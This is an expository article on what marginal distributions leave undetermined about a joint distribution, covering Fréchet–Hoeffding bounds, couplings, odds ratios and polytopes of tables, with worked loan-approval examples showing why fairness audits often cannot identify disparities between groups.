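# What marginal distributions leave unknown about a joint distribution: couplings, Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds and the limits of fairness audits

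## What does it mean to know the marginals but not the joint distribution?

The joint distribution of two or more variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. The marginal distribution of one variable, or its marginal, gives the probabilities of that variable's values alone. You can get the marginals by adding up entries of the joint distribution, but the marginals usually don't determine the joint distribution, because many joint distributions share the same marginals. This makes it harder to check whether a lender or an employer treats groups differently, since auditors often have only marginals to start from.

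Take a lender that received 1,000 loan applications and approved 500 of them. The lender has no record of any applicant's ethnicity. A census shows that 60% of the people in its area belong to group A and 40% to group B, and the lender supposes that its applicants resemble their neighbours, which would put 600 applications in group A and 400 in group B. (People who apply for loans may well differ from people who don't, but grant the supposition for now.) Here is everything the lender knows:

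| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 500 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 500 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The totals along the edges, divided by 1,000, are the two marginals. The four empty cells, divided by 1,000, would be the joint distribution.

An auditor needs something from inside the table, namely the approval rate within each group. That is a conditional probability, the probability of one event among the cases where another holds, and it equals a joint probability divided by a marginal one:

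P(approved | A) = P(approved and A) / P(A)

The lender knows the denominator, 0.60, but not the numerator. If 360 of the approved applicants belonged to group A, the rate would be 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. If 300 did, it would be 50%.

Multiplying the marginals gives the correct joint distribution only when decision and group are independent, meaning that both groups have the same approval rate. Here the product is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, so the top left cell would be 300 and the rest would follow by subtraction. An auditor who fills in the table this way will find no disparity, because they have assumed there is none.

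### The disparities an audit measures

The simplest measure is demographic disparity, which Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) define in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* as the rate of favourable decisions (here, approvals) in one group minus the rate in the other. Dividing one rate by the other instead gives a ratio, which equals 1 at parity. Each row below fills in the lender's table differently while matching all of its totals.

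| Approved in A | Approved in B | Rate in A | Rate in B | Demographic disparity (A − B) | Ratio (B / A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 360 | 140 | 60% | 35% | +25 points | 0.58 |
| 270 | 230 | 45% | 57.5% | −12.5 points | 1.28 |

So we can't tell from the lender's totals whether it treated the groups alike, favoured A heavily, or favoured B.

The difference and the ratio between two groups' approval rates can give quite different impressions of the same decisions. Rates of 4% and 2% differ by only two percentage points, but their ratio is 0.5. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures and notes that small shifts in the underlying rates can change the ratio a great deal.

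The best-known threshold for the ratio is 0.8, which comes from US guidance on hiring, not lending. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the lender were an employer, the second row of the table would fall below this threshold, since 35 / 60 = 0.58. So would the third, where group A is the disadvantaged group, since 45 / 57.5 = 0.78.

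The rule allows exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Under the guidelines, if an employer kept no data on adverse impact and a group is underrepresented in its jobs compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

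The rule's legal standing is in doubt. The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 9 June 2026) called the guidelines' reading of the federal job discrimination statute unconstitutional because it allows liability for unequal effects alone, but noted that the guidelines were still in effect. The EEOC then planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The article adds that disparate-impact liability is written into the statute and would survive the rescission. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. With or without a legal threshold, an auditor needs both groups' approval rates to compute the ratio.

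Demographic disparity ignores whether the applicants were good risks. To take that into account an auditor needs a further variable, the true outcome, which here is whether the applicant would repay the loan if approved. Suppose that the second row of the table above is the correct one, and that someone could see the true outcomes too:

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default | All |
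|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 320 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 500 |
| Refused | 80 | 160 | 80 | 180 | 500 |
| All | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the approval rate among people whose true outcome is positive. It is 320 / 400 = 80% in group A and 120 / 200 = 60% in group B, so the true positive rate disparity is 20 points. Kallus and colleagues interpret this disparity as unequal opportunity for equally qualified people. It can be zero while demographic disparity remains. Suppose a lender with perfect foresight approved exactly the 600 applicants who would repay. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, but its demographic disparity would be 400 / 600 − 200 / 400, or about 17 points, because a larger share of group A would repay.

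Auditors can also compare repayment rates among approved applicants. In group A, 320 of 360 would repay (89%), and in group B, 120 of 140 would (86%), a gap of three points. The same table therefore contains gaps of 25, 20 and 3 points, and auditors have to decide which one matters before considering missing data.

The true outcome is missing for refused applicants. They take out no loan, so nobody sees whether they would have repaid it.

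### Sampling error and unidentifiability

Two different things can make an auditor unsure of a disparity, and more data helps with only one of them.

Suppose first that the lender had recorded everyone's group and found the 25-point gap. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample from a larger population, the gap in that population may be a little larger or smaller because of sampling error. The usual 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. With 100,000 applicants and the same rates, it would be about 0.6 points. An auditor can keep reducing this error by sampling more applicants, as far as the budget allows.

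If the lender again has no group records but grows to 100,000 applicants, it knows its totals very precisely: 50,000 approvals, 60,000 applicants from group A and 40,000 from group B. Those totals still fit 30,000 approvals in A and 20,000 in B, which means no disparity, as well as 36,000 and 14,000, which means a disparity of 25 points. The extra 99,000 applicants make the approval rate and group shares more precise, but they don't help the lender determine how approvals are divided between the groups.

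Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observable data fixes its value, and unidentified if several values are consistent with that distribution. The definition refers to the distribution rather than a particular dataset because even infinitely many observations of that kind could reveal nothing more than the distribution. The lender's approval rate is identified, but its demographic disparity is not. Kallus and colleagues prove that disparity is generally unidentified when decisions are in one dataset and group membership is in another, except in special cases where the variables shared by both datasets fully determine either the decision or group membership.

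They conclude that any single estimate of an unidentified disparity is "fundamentally spurious". That seems right for an estimate presented as following from the data alone, but an estimate that rests on an openly stated assumption deserves as much trust as the assumption does.

The data do support a range of values. The identified set of an unidentified quantity contains every value that fits the observable data and the auditor's assumptions. In principle, one could find it by listing every joint distribution that fits and computing the disparity for each. The lender's identified set contains 0, +25 and −12.5 points, and many other values. Adding assumptions can shrink this set. If the auditor assumed that group B did not have the higher approval rate, that would rule out every table with a negative disparity, and the set would start at zero.

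Bounds on a quantity can be correct but wider than necessary. Any demographic disparity lies between −100 and +100 points, but the lender's cannot reach +100, because the lender would have had to approve all 600 applicants in group A and nobody in group B, and it made only 500 approvals. Sharp bounds cannot be tightened without more data or assumptions, because each endpoint is the value for some joint distribution consistent with what is known. For a single cell of the table, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, the smallest and largest joint probability that two marginals allow, are sharp.

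Readers of an audit need to know whether its bounds are sharp, because loose bounds may be wide only because the analyst did not derive the tightest ones possible. The width of sharp bounds is exactly how much the data and assumptions leave undetermined. If the whole range lies above zero, even a wide range establishes that a disparity exists and in which direction, though its size remains unknown.

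### Where audits meet the gap

Social scientists were the first to face this problem, which they call ecological inference. They were trying to learn about individuals or groups from totals for areas. For example, they used each district's election results and census counts to estimate how members of an ethnic group voted. In fairness audits, the problem takes three forms.

Group membership is often the missing variable, as it is for the lender. When Kallus and colleagues wrote, US lenders could not collect race or ethnicity from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, and health plans lacked the information for most of their members. Auditors then use proxies, observed variables such as surname or address that help predict a person's group. The lender has decisions and proxies, the census has proxies and groups, and no identifier links a person's records across the two files.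 Proxies split the table of decisions by group into many smaller tables, but the cells of each are still unknown. For applicants named Jones in a given postcode, the lender knows what share it approved and public data supply an estimate of each group's share, but neither source gives the share who were both in a given group and approved.

Ramineni and colleagues describe a bank that knows exactly how its model uses savings and occupation to make decisions, but can't calculate the model's approval rate for an ethnic group. To do that, the bank would multiply the model's approval probability for each combination of savings and occupation by the share of the group with that combination, then add up the products. It doesn't know those shares, because its own data cover savings and occupation while the census covers occupation and ethnicity. If members of one group have lower savings than others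 in the same occupation, the model may refuse them more often, and neither dataset would show it. An outside auditor can have even less information, with access to the model's outputs but no applicant data.

In other audits, the auditor knows the groups but cannot link the true outcomes to the decisions. For group A in the larger table, an auditor might know that the lender approved 360 of the 600 members and learn from a separate source that 400 of the 600 would repay. The true positive rate depends on how many of those 400 the lender approved. It is 80% if the lender approved 320 of them and 60% if it approved 240, and both numbers fit the totals. The auditor can therefore compute demographic disparity exactly and still not know the true positive rate in either group.

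In the remaining form, every published result is correct but covers only one attribute or one system. An employer may report selection rates for women and men, and separately for each ethnic group, but these don't determine the rate for women of a particular ethnic group. Similarly, two lenders may each report that they refuse half of all applicants. Their reports would be the same whether they refuse the same people, so that half the applicants can't borrow from either, or opposite halves, so that everyone can borrow from one of them.

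## Why does one number stay free in a two-by-two table, and how far can it move?

The lender's table has four empty cells, but the auditor is missing only one number, because any one cell gives the other three by subtraction from the totals. If 360 approved applicants belong to group A, then 140 approved applicants belong to B, and the refused applicants split into 240 from A and 260 from B.

Write p for the share of applicants the lender approves, q for the share who belong to group A, and t for the share who are both approved and in group A. The totals then give every cell in terms of t:

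| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | t | p − t | p |
| Refused | q − t | 1 − p − q + t | 1 − p |
| All | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The two row totals and two column totals give four equations for the table's four entries, but only three are independent. The row totals add up to 1 and so do the column totals, so both row totals and one column total determine the other column total. Kallus and colleagues accordingly count three independent constraints on four unknowns. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) counts differently. The four entries must add up to 1, which leaves three degrees of freedom (numbers that can vary independently), and the two marginals take up two of them, leaving one.

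Karl Pearson got this count wrong when he introduced the chi-squared test in 1900. The test measures how far a table's cells lie from what independence would predict, and Pearson thought that a two-by-two table had three degrees of freedom for this purpose. Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1922 that it has one. Yates (1984) reports in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* that the statistician Udny Yule was not fully satisfied with Fisher's proof, but had constructed 350 two-by-two tables using mechanical devices designed to give independent results, and these tables agreed with Fisher's count.

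The marginals determine t only when one of them is 0 or 1. If the lender approves everyone, t equals q, and if every applicant belongs to group A, t equals p. If the lender approves nobody, or has no applicants from group A, t is 0.

### The range of the free number

Probabilities can't be negative. Applying that to each of the four cells gives four inequalities:

- t ≥ 0
- p − t ≥ 0, so t ≤ p
- q − t ≥ 0, so t ≤ q
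- 1 − p − q + t ≥ 0, so t ≥ p + q − 1

Together they are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for two events:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q)

The upper bound holds because the approved members of group A can't outnumber either the approved applicants or the members of group A. The lower bound is above zero when the sizes of those two sets add up to more than the total number of applicants, so the sets have to overlap. The first lender had 1,000 applicants, including 600 from group A. It approved 500. Those two counts add up to 1,100, so at least 100 applicants must be in both sets.

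Every t that satisfies the inequalities gives a coupling, a joint distribution with the given marginals, because the four entries of the table are then non-negative and add up to 1. The bounds are sharp because the two endpoints also satisfy the inequalities.

Take a second lender, which approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and had 700 from group A. Here p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, so t lies between 0.3 and 0.6. These are the tables at the two ends:

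| | A, lower end | B, lower end | A, upper end | B, upper end | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Refused | 400 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| All | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Approval rate | 43% | 100% | 86% | 0% | 60% |

At the lower end the lender approved everyone in group B, and at the upper end it approved none of them. Both tables are consistent with the totals. Hardly anyone would believe that a real lender produced either one, but only because they know something about lenders beyond these totals.

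The free number can take any value between its minimum and maximum. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) proves that every two-by-two joint distribution with given marginals is a weighted average of the tables at those two extremes. Equal weights, for example, give the second lender 450 approvals in group A and 150 in group B.

The width of the range also has a simple form. It is

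min(p, q) − max(0, p + q − 1) = min(p, q) + min(0, 1 − p − q)

Adding 1 − p − q to p gives 1 − q, and adding it to q gives 1 − p. So the right-hand side is the smallest of four numbers:

width = min(p, 1 − p, q, 1 − q)

The width equals the smallest of the table's four row and column totals. It is 0.4 for the first lender and 0.3 for the second. It can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the lender approves half of the applicants and each group makes up half of the applicants. It is zero only when a marginal is 0 or 1, and small only when one of the four categories is rare.

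George Boole worked out limits of this kind in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), in a chapter called "Of Statistical Conditions". Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, lists that chapter and an 1847 work by Augustus De Morgan as the classics on whether a set of frequencies is consistent. Maurice Fréchet derived the inequalities explicitly in 1935, and Wassily Hoeffding published bounds for whole distribution functions in 1940. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates Fréchet's 1951 theorem on the subject. If one variable has chance u of falling at or below some threshold, and another has chance v of falling at or below its own threshold, the chance that both do lies between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v). Matching high values with high values attains the upper bound, and matching high with low attains the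 lower one.

*Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) extends the result to data in which some records show both variables and others show only one. If every record shows at least one variable and the analyst knows the overall marginals, the unknown part splits into two separate problems of the kind solved here, and both ends of the range are again attainable.

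### From the free number to the disparity

Group A's approval rate is t / q and group B's is (p − t) / (1 − q). Demographic disparity is the first minus the second, and putting the two over a common denominator gives

disparity = [t(1 − q) − q(p − t)] / (q(1 − q)) = (t − pq) / (q(1 − q))

Epidemiologists use the same formula for the difference in risk between people with and without an exposure. *Quantifying Sufficient Randomness for Causal Inference* (2021) derives it in that setting.

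The numerator is the gap between t and pq, the value t would have if decision and group were independent. Hasenclever and Scholz (2013), in *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables*, call this gap D and write every table with given marginals as the independent table with D added to the two cells on one diagonal and subtracted from the other two. The denominator depends only on group sizes, so the disparity is proportional to D. For the first lender, q(1 − q) is 0.24, and each approval moved from group B to group A raises the disparity by 0.001 / 0.24, or about 0.4 percentage points.

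For the second lender, pq is 0.42 and q(1 − q) is 0.21. The disparity therefore lies between (0.30 − 0.42) / 0.21 = −0.57 and (0.60 − 0.42) / 0.21 = +0.86, or −57 to +86 points. For the first lender, the full range is −83 to +83 points.

### What two bare marginals can never show

Both of those ranges include zero, and so does every other. In terms of D, the non-negative cells require

−min(pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ D ≤ min(p(1 − q), q(1 − p))

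Unless a marginal is 0 or 1, all four products are positive, so the lower limit on D is below zero and the upper limit is above it. D can therefore be zero, or take some values on either side. This means an auditor can't tell from the two marginals alone whether a disparity exists or which group is worse off. To exclude zero, the auditor needs more information, such as proxies that divide the applicants into strata. The same bounds apply within each stratum.

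The marginals can still limit a group's approval rate, but how much they limit it depends heavily on the group's size. Group A's rate is t / q. It can be 0% only if there are enough refusals to cover the whole group, which means q ≤ 1 − p. It can be 100% only if there are enough approvals to do so, which means q ≤ p. So a group smaller than both p and 1 − p can have any approval rate from 0% to 100%, and an auditor can learn nothing about that rate from the totals. This is true of group B at both lenders.

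Many of the minorities that an audit is meant to protect are so small that the marginals put no limit on their approval rate. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its applicants, and 5% of all applicants belong to a minority. From these totals alone, the majority's approval rate must lie between 55 / 95 and 60 / 95, or roughly 58% to 63%, while the minority's could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Rare decisions give a narrower range for the disparity. If a lender approves only 2% of applicants and 60% of applicants belong to group A, the approval rate can't exceed 3.3% in group A or 5% in group B. The disparity must then lie between −5 and +3.3 percentage points. Even within this range, all the approvals may have gone to one group. The ratio of the two rates can therefore take any value from zero upward, so the totals don't determine whether the lender would pass a four-fifths test.

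### The odds ratio

Statisticians often describe the free number in another way. The odds of approval in a group are the number approved divided by the number refused, and the odds ratio is the odds in group A divided by the odds in group B:

odds ratio = t(1 − p − q + t) / ((p − t)(q − t))

In the table where the first lender approved 360 applicants from group A and 140 from group B, the odds of approval are 360 / 240 = 1.5 for group A and 140 / 260 ≈ 0.54 for group B, so the odds ratio is about 2.8. The odds ratio equals 1 if and only if decision and group are independent, as Stern, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *Posterior Invariance of Multiplicative Contrasts under Margin Constraints in Contingency Tables*.

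For given marginals, increasing t raises both factors in the numerator of the odds ratio and lowers both in the denominator. The odds ratio therefore rises from 0 at the lower bound, where one of the cells in the numerator is empty, towards infinity at the upper bound. Each value of t gives a different odds ratio, so p, q and the odds ratio together determine the whole table.

This second description is useful because its range doesn't depend on the marginals. Suppose the first lender's applications from group B doubled and it still approved 35% of them. It would approve 280 and refuse 520. Its overall approval rate would fall from 50% to 46% and t would fall from 0.36 to 0.26, but the odds ratio would stay at 2.8. Hasenclever and Scholz prove that multiplying any row or column by any positive number, then rescaling so that the cells add up to 1, leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Yule used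 this fact in 1912 to convert any table into a standard one with the same odds ratio and all its marginals equal to one half.

*A geometric power analysis for general log-linear models* (2023) calls this property variation independence. Any marginals strictly between 0 and 1 are compatible with every positive odds ratio. The difference between two approval rates lacks this property because its possible range shrinks when approvals are rare, as the 2% lender showed. George Barnard, replying to Yates in 1984, gave this as a reason to prefer the log odds ratio.

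For an audit the same property is a drawback, because the odds ratio alone doesn't show how far apart two approval rates are. An odds ratio of 2 can mean rates of 50% and 33%, a gap of 17 percentage points, or rates of 2% and 1%, a gap of one point.

### Do the totals carry any information about the odds ratio?

Every odds ratio is compatible with every pair of marginals, so the true marginal distributions carry no information about the odds ratio. The totals of an actual sample carry almost none, and statisticians have argued since 1935 about the little they do carry.

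In that year Fisher was defending a test of whether two groups have equal rates. The test compares the observed table with every other table that has the same totals. To justify it, Fisher asked readers to "blot out the contents of the table" and consider what they could learn from the totals alone, according to *How Informative Is the Marginal Information in a 2 × 2 Table* (2024). If the totals contain no information about the association, an analyst loses nothing by treating them as fixed. Schervish, Kadane and colleagues (2025), in *Information lost by conditioning on the random margins in a two-by-two table*, stress that this argument is conditional and that Fisher never asserted that the totals are uninformative. Treating the totals as fixed is also practical because it reduces a problem with three unknowns to a problem with one, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) mentions.

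The total number of approvals contains some information about what lies inside the table, because the spread of totals across repeated samples depends on the disparity between groups. Suppose a lender repeatedly draws 600 applicants at random from group A and 400 from group B, and records only the total approved each time. If both groups have an approval rate of 50%, the total averages 500 with a standard deviation of 15.8. If the rates are 60% and 35%, the average is still 500, but the standard deviation is 15.3, because approvals within each group are slightly more predictable. The lender has only one total, though, and it would take something like two thousand repetitions to tell these two spreads apart with any confidence.

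Yates, who sided with Fisher, allowed for exceptions "in extreme cases and in repeated sampling". In the extreme case, everyone in the first group succeeds and nobody in the second does, so the number of successes always equals the size of the first group. A total very close to that size would therefore be what Yates called "somewhat shaky evidence" of a large difference. If the two groups were the same size, though, the totals would be no evidence of which one had done better.

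R. L. Plackett calculated in 1977 how the probability of the observed totals varies with the odds ratio, and concluded that the totals provide little information about it. Barnard compared the totals with the contents of a small table in which all three people in one group succeed and all three in the other fail. Given the totals, the contents are 8.4 times as likely if the odds ratio is about 7.4 as if it is 1. The totals themselves are only 1.17 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, the contents hold almost 14 times as much information. Barnard added that using the information in the totals requires guessing the overall level of success. Murray Aitkin and John Hinde objected in the same discussion that the totals do in general contain information, though perhaps a negligible amount in large samples.

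Schervish and colleagues have now proved both of Aitkin and Hinde's claims. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. As the table grows, the totals' share of the information about the odds ratio approaches zero, provided no cell has a true probability of zero. When the true odds ratio is 1 and the table is a random sample of n people, the share is exactly 1/n. The totals for 1,000 applicants then contain as much information about the odds ratio as one applicant whose group and decision are both recorded.

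An auditor would therefore learn far more about the association from even a few dozen linked records than from the totals of a large table.

An auditor who can collect linked records can fix one set of totals in advance, for example by sampling 200 people from each group. Stern and colleagues show that this gives the same Bayesian inference about the odds ratio as simple random sampling, if the analyst's prior beliefs about the group sizes are independent of those about the rates within groups. Fixing both sets of totals can lose information.

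Some statisticians still try to learn more from the totals alone. *How Informative Is the Marginal Information in a 2 × 2 Table* reviews one such attempt, the aggregate association index. To calculate it, they plot the chi-squared statistic against every approval rate that the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds allow for one group, then find the percentage of the area under the curve that lies above the threshold for statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, the index is about 98 for the first lender's totals and would be about 85 for 100 applicants with the same proportions. The article acknowledges that the index depends on the sample size and proposes a replacement that doesn't.

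An auditor could misread that 98 as strong evidence of a disparity. The first lender's totals fit 401 tables, including one with no disparity. In 370 of the 401, the association would be statistically significant, because with 1,000 applicants even a modest gap is significant.

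## What is the full set of joint distributions when there are more categories or variables?

A two-by-two table with known marginals has one free number because each variable takes only two values. Audits are rarely that small. Lenders assign score bands as well as approving or refusing applications, censuses list more than two ethnic groups, and an auditor may have to combine three or four variables from different files. The joint distribution then has several free numbers, and the value of one can limit the possible values of the others.

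All the couplings of given marginals form the coupling set, or Fréchet class. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that this set is never empty, because multiplying the marginals always gives a coupling, called the independent coupling. It adds that the set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two couplings is also a coupling. The set usually has infinitely many members.

### Three couplings of the same marginals

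Suppose a lender holds the credit scores of 1,000 applicants and a tax office holds their incomes, with no way to link the two files. The scores are low for 200 applicants, medium for 500 and high for 300. Incomes are low for 400, medium for 400 and high for 200.

We get the most positively dependent coupling, called the comonotone coupling, by sorting the applicants by score and the incomes by size, both from lowest to highest, and matching them by position. Reversing one of the orders gives the countermonotone coupling, the most negatively dependent one. Each entry below lists the numbers of applicants with low, middling and high income.

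| Score | Independent | Comonotone | Countermonotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (200) | 80, 80, 40 | 200, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 200 |
| Medium (500) | 200, 200, 100 | 200, 300, 0 | 100, 400, 0 |
| High (300) | 120, 120, 60 | 0, 100, 200 | 300, 0, 0 |

These two extremes attain the bounds in Fréchet's 1951 theorem. Write F(x, y) for the cumulative distribution function, the probability that the first variable is at most x and the second at most y, and F₁ and F₂ for the same functions of each variable alone. The bounds are then

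max(F₁(x) + F₂(y) − 1, 0) ≤ F(x, y) ≤ min(F₁(x), F₂(y))

For example, 70% of applicants have a low or medium score and 40% have a low income, so between 10% and 40% have both. The comonotone table has 200 + 200 = 400 such applicants and the countermonotone table has 0 + 100 = 100. With two variables, one coupling attains the upper bound at every x and y, and another attains the lower bound at every x and y.

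The same two couplings give the highest and lowest correlation. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, trace the result for the maximum to Hoeffding and Fréchet. If the bands are numbered 1 to 3, the correlation between score and income can be anything from −0.92 to +0.80. It can't reach −1 or +1 because the two marginals have different shapes.

The comonotone and countermonotone couplings do not give bounds on every quantity. The comonotone table has 300 applicants with a medium score and a middling income, and the countermonotone table has 400, but the true range for that cell is 0 to 400, by the two-event bounds of the previous section. Both couplings also require each variable to have an order, and ethnic groups have none.

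### What Sklar's theorem adds

Sklar's theorem separates what the auditor knows from what is missing. A copula is a joint distribution function whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem, as Puccetti and Wang state it, is that every joint distribution function can be written as

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

for some copula C, and that any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. The marginals supply F₁ and F₂, and C is the part they don't determine. The independent coupling has C(u, v) = uv, the comonotone coupling has min(u, v) and the countermonotone coupling has max(u + v − 1, 0).

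A joint distribution has exactly one copula if its marginals are continuous, but not if its variables are categorical. A two-by-two table depends on the copula's value at a single point, C(1 − p, 1 − q), where p is the approval rate and q is group A's share. Very different copulas can have the same value there and so produce the same table. An analyst who fills in the lender's table with a standard copula is therefore assuming the value of the free number.

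### Why the lower bound breaks down with three variables

A joint distribution can reach the upper bound for any number of variables, because they can all be matched from lowest to highest. With three or more variables, no similar matching reaches the lower bound in general. If the second and third variables both always fall when the first rises, they rise and fall together instead of moving in opposite directions.

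Suppose three coins each have a 40% chance of heads. Any two of them reach the lower bound only if they never show heads together. All three pairs can't reach it at once, because the three heads events would then be mutually exclusive and their probabilities would add up to 120%.

Each bound is still attainable on its own. Some joint distribution keeps coins 1 and 2 from ever showing heads together, and another does the same for coins 1 and 3. Mohammed (2026), in *Joint Exclusivity*, describes this as global failure combined with pointwise attainability. The lower bound for three variables, max(F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − 2, 0), is the smallest possible value at each point, but the function formed by those values is generally not a distribution function.

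Several events can be mutually exclusive only if their probabilities add up to at most 1. Mohammed gives the example of an insurer with ten policies, each with a 15% chance of a claim. These probabilities add up to 1.5, so the claims can't be mutually exclusive. Three equally likely events can be mutually exclusive only if each has a probability of at most one third. If the only requirement is that all three never occur together, each can have a probability of up to two thirds.

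When three binary variables have equal probabilities above one third, more than one joint distribution can count as "most negatively dependent". Fontana and Semeraro (2025) work out the equal-probability case in *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions*. For three coins that each land heads 40% of the time, the number of heads varies least if it is always 1 or 2. This happens if coins 1 and 2 land heads together 20% of the time, more often than independent coins would, and coin 3 never lands heads with either. It can also happen with a joint distribution that treats all three coins alike. An auditor looking for the worst case with three variables therefore has to specify first which quantity it should be worst for.

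### The free numbers in a larger table

Take a table with r rows and c columns and known totals. Fill in every cell except those in the last row and last column. Subtraction from the row totals gives the last column, and subtraction from the column totals gives the last row. The auditor therefore needs to supply

(r − 1)(c − 1)

numbers. Counting equations gives the same answer, because the r + c totals provide only r + c − 1 independent equations for rc cells, as De Loera and Kim (2013), in *Combinatorics and Geometry of Transportation Polytopes*, show. The score and income table has four free numbers. A yes-or-no decision crossed with six ethnic groups has five.

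The tables that fit the totals form a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and corners. Each face comes from the condition that some cell can't be negative. The corners, called vertices, are the tables that aren't weighted averages of other tables in the polytope, and every other table is a weighted average of the vertices. For a two-by-two table the polytope is a line segment with two vertices, the ends of the Fréchet–Hoeffding range.

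A vertex has at most r + c − 1 non-empty cells. If the totals are whole numbers, the cells at each vertex are too, so the extreme tables are possible counts of people. The number of vertices grows quickly with the size of the table. De Loera and Kim list between three and six for a typical two-by-three table, and up to 360 for a four-by-four one.

This polytope also matters to people who publish totals from private records. De Loera and Kim describe these publishers' worry that a "data thief" could deduce the individual cells from the totals. An auditor who has only the totals attempts the same deduction to check for unfairness.

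### A two-by-three example

A third lender received 500 applications from group A, 300 from B and 200 from C, and approved 400 of the 1,000. Let a, b and c be the approvals in each group, so that a + b + c = 400. The polytope has two free numbers and is a pentagon. These are its vertices:

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved in C | Rate in A | Rate in B | Rate in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
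| 400 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Bounding one cell at a time gives 0 to 400 for a, 0 to 300 for b and 0 to 200 for c. Each bound is sharp, but not every combination of values within the bounds is possible. If all three cells were at their upper limits, the lender would have approved 900 people. Even B and C can't both have an approval rate of 100%, because that would take 500 approvals.

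This affects the numbers an auditor would report when comparing group A's approval rate with the simple average of the rates in B and C. The largest deficit for A that any table attains is 83 points, at the third vertex, where A's rate is 0% and the other two are 67% and 100%. A's largest lead is 80 points, at the first vertex. Combining the separate bounds would allow a deficit of 100 points, with nobody approved in A and everybody approved in B and C, but no table with 400 approvals has those rates.

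### Finding the extremes by linear programming

The comparison in that example is linear, which means the auditor can compute it by multiplying each cell by a fixed weight and adding the results. Each approval in A adds 1/500, each approval in B subtracts 1/600, each approval in C subtracts 1/400, and refusals add nothing. Any difference between group approval rates is linear if the group sizes are known.

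A linear quantity changes at a constant rate, possibly zero, along any straight line through the polytope. Its maximum and minimum over the whole polytope therefore occur at vertices, perhaps at several of them. Finding the maximum or minimum is a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

With only two rows, an auditor can solve it by hand. To make A's deficit as large as possible, the auditor assigns the 400 approvals where each one lowers the comparison most. The first 200 go to group C and the other 200 to group B, which gives the third vertex. Larger tables need a solver, which typically finds the answer without listing every vertex.

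Discrete optimal transport is the same problem. Factories with known supplies ship goods to customers with known demands, each route has a cost per unit, and the planner wants the cheapest set of shipments. In an audit, the decisions are the factories, the groups are the customers, and the weights replace the shipping costs. De Loera and Kim count transport problems among the first linear programmes studied. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that Gaspard Monge's older version can be unsolvable because it requires each source to send everything to one destination. Leonid Kantorovich's version lets a source split its supply, which an auditor needs because a lender can approve some members of a group and refuse others.

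The ratio of two approval rates also has its extremes at vertices, even though it isn't linear. B's rate is at least 0.8 times A's exactly when B's rate minus 0.8 times A's is zero or more, and that difference is linear.

Further data add equations to the programme. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* gives an example with the incomes of three generations, where an analyst wants to know what share of families stay in the bottom fifth throughout. The marginals alone allow up to 20%. Incomplete records reduce this maximum to 11.25%, even though no record shows two incomes from the same family. A record that shows an income above the bottom fifth rules its family out. Subtracting the recorded incomes from the known marginals also shows how many of the missing incomes are low.

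### Two tables that share a variable

Auditors often have two tables with a variable in common, such as occupation in the earlier example of a bank's savings data and a census of ethnicity. Two such tables can always be joined if they agree on the shared variable. One valid joint distribution is

P(savings, occupation, ethnicity) = P(savings, occupation) × P(occupation, ethnicity) / P(occupation)

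which treats savings and ethnicity as independent within each occupation. If the tables disagree, for instance because half of the bank's customers are manual workers but only 40% of the census population are, no joint distribution can match both.

The formula gives one of many possible couplings. Each occupation is a stratum with its own table of savings by ethnicity, and only that table's totals are known. Suppose 1,000 people are divided as follows.

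| Occupation | Low savings | Group B | Both: minimum | Both: if independent | Both: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (500) | 400 | 250 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Office (500) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 300 | 150 | 205 | 300 |

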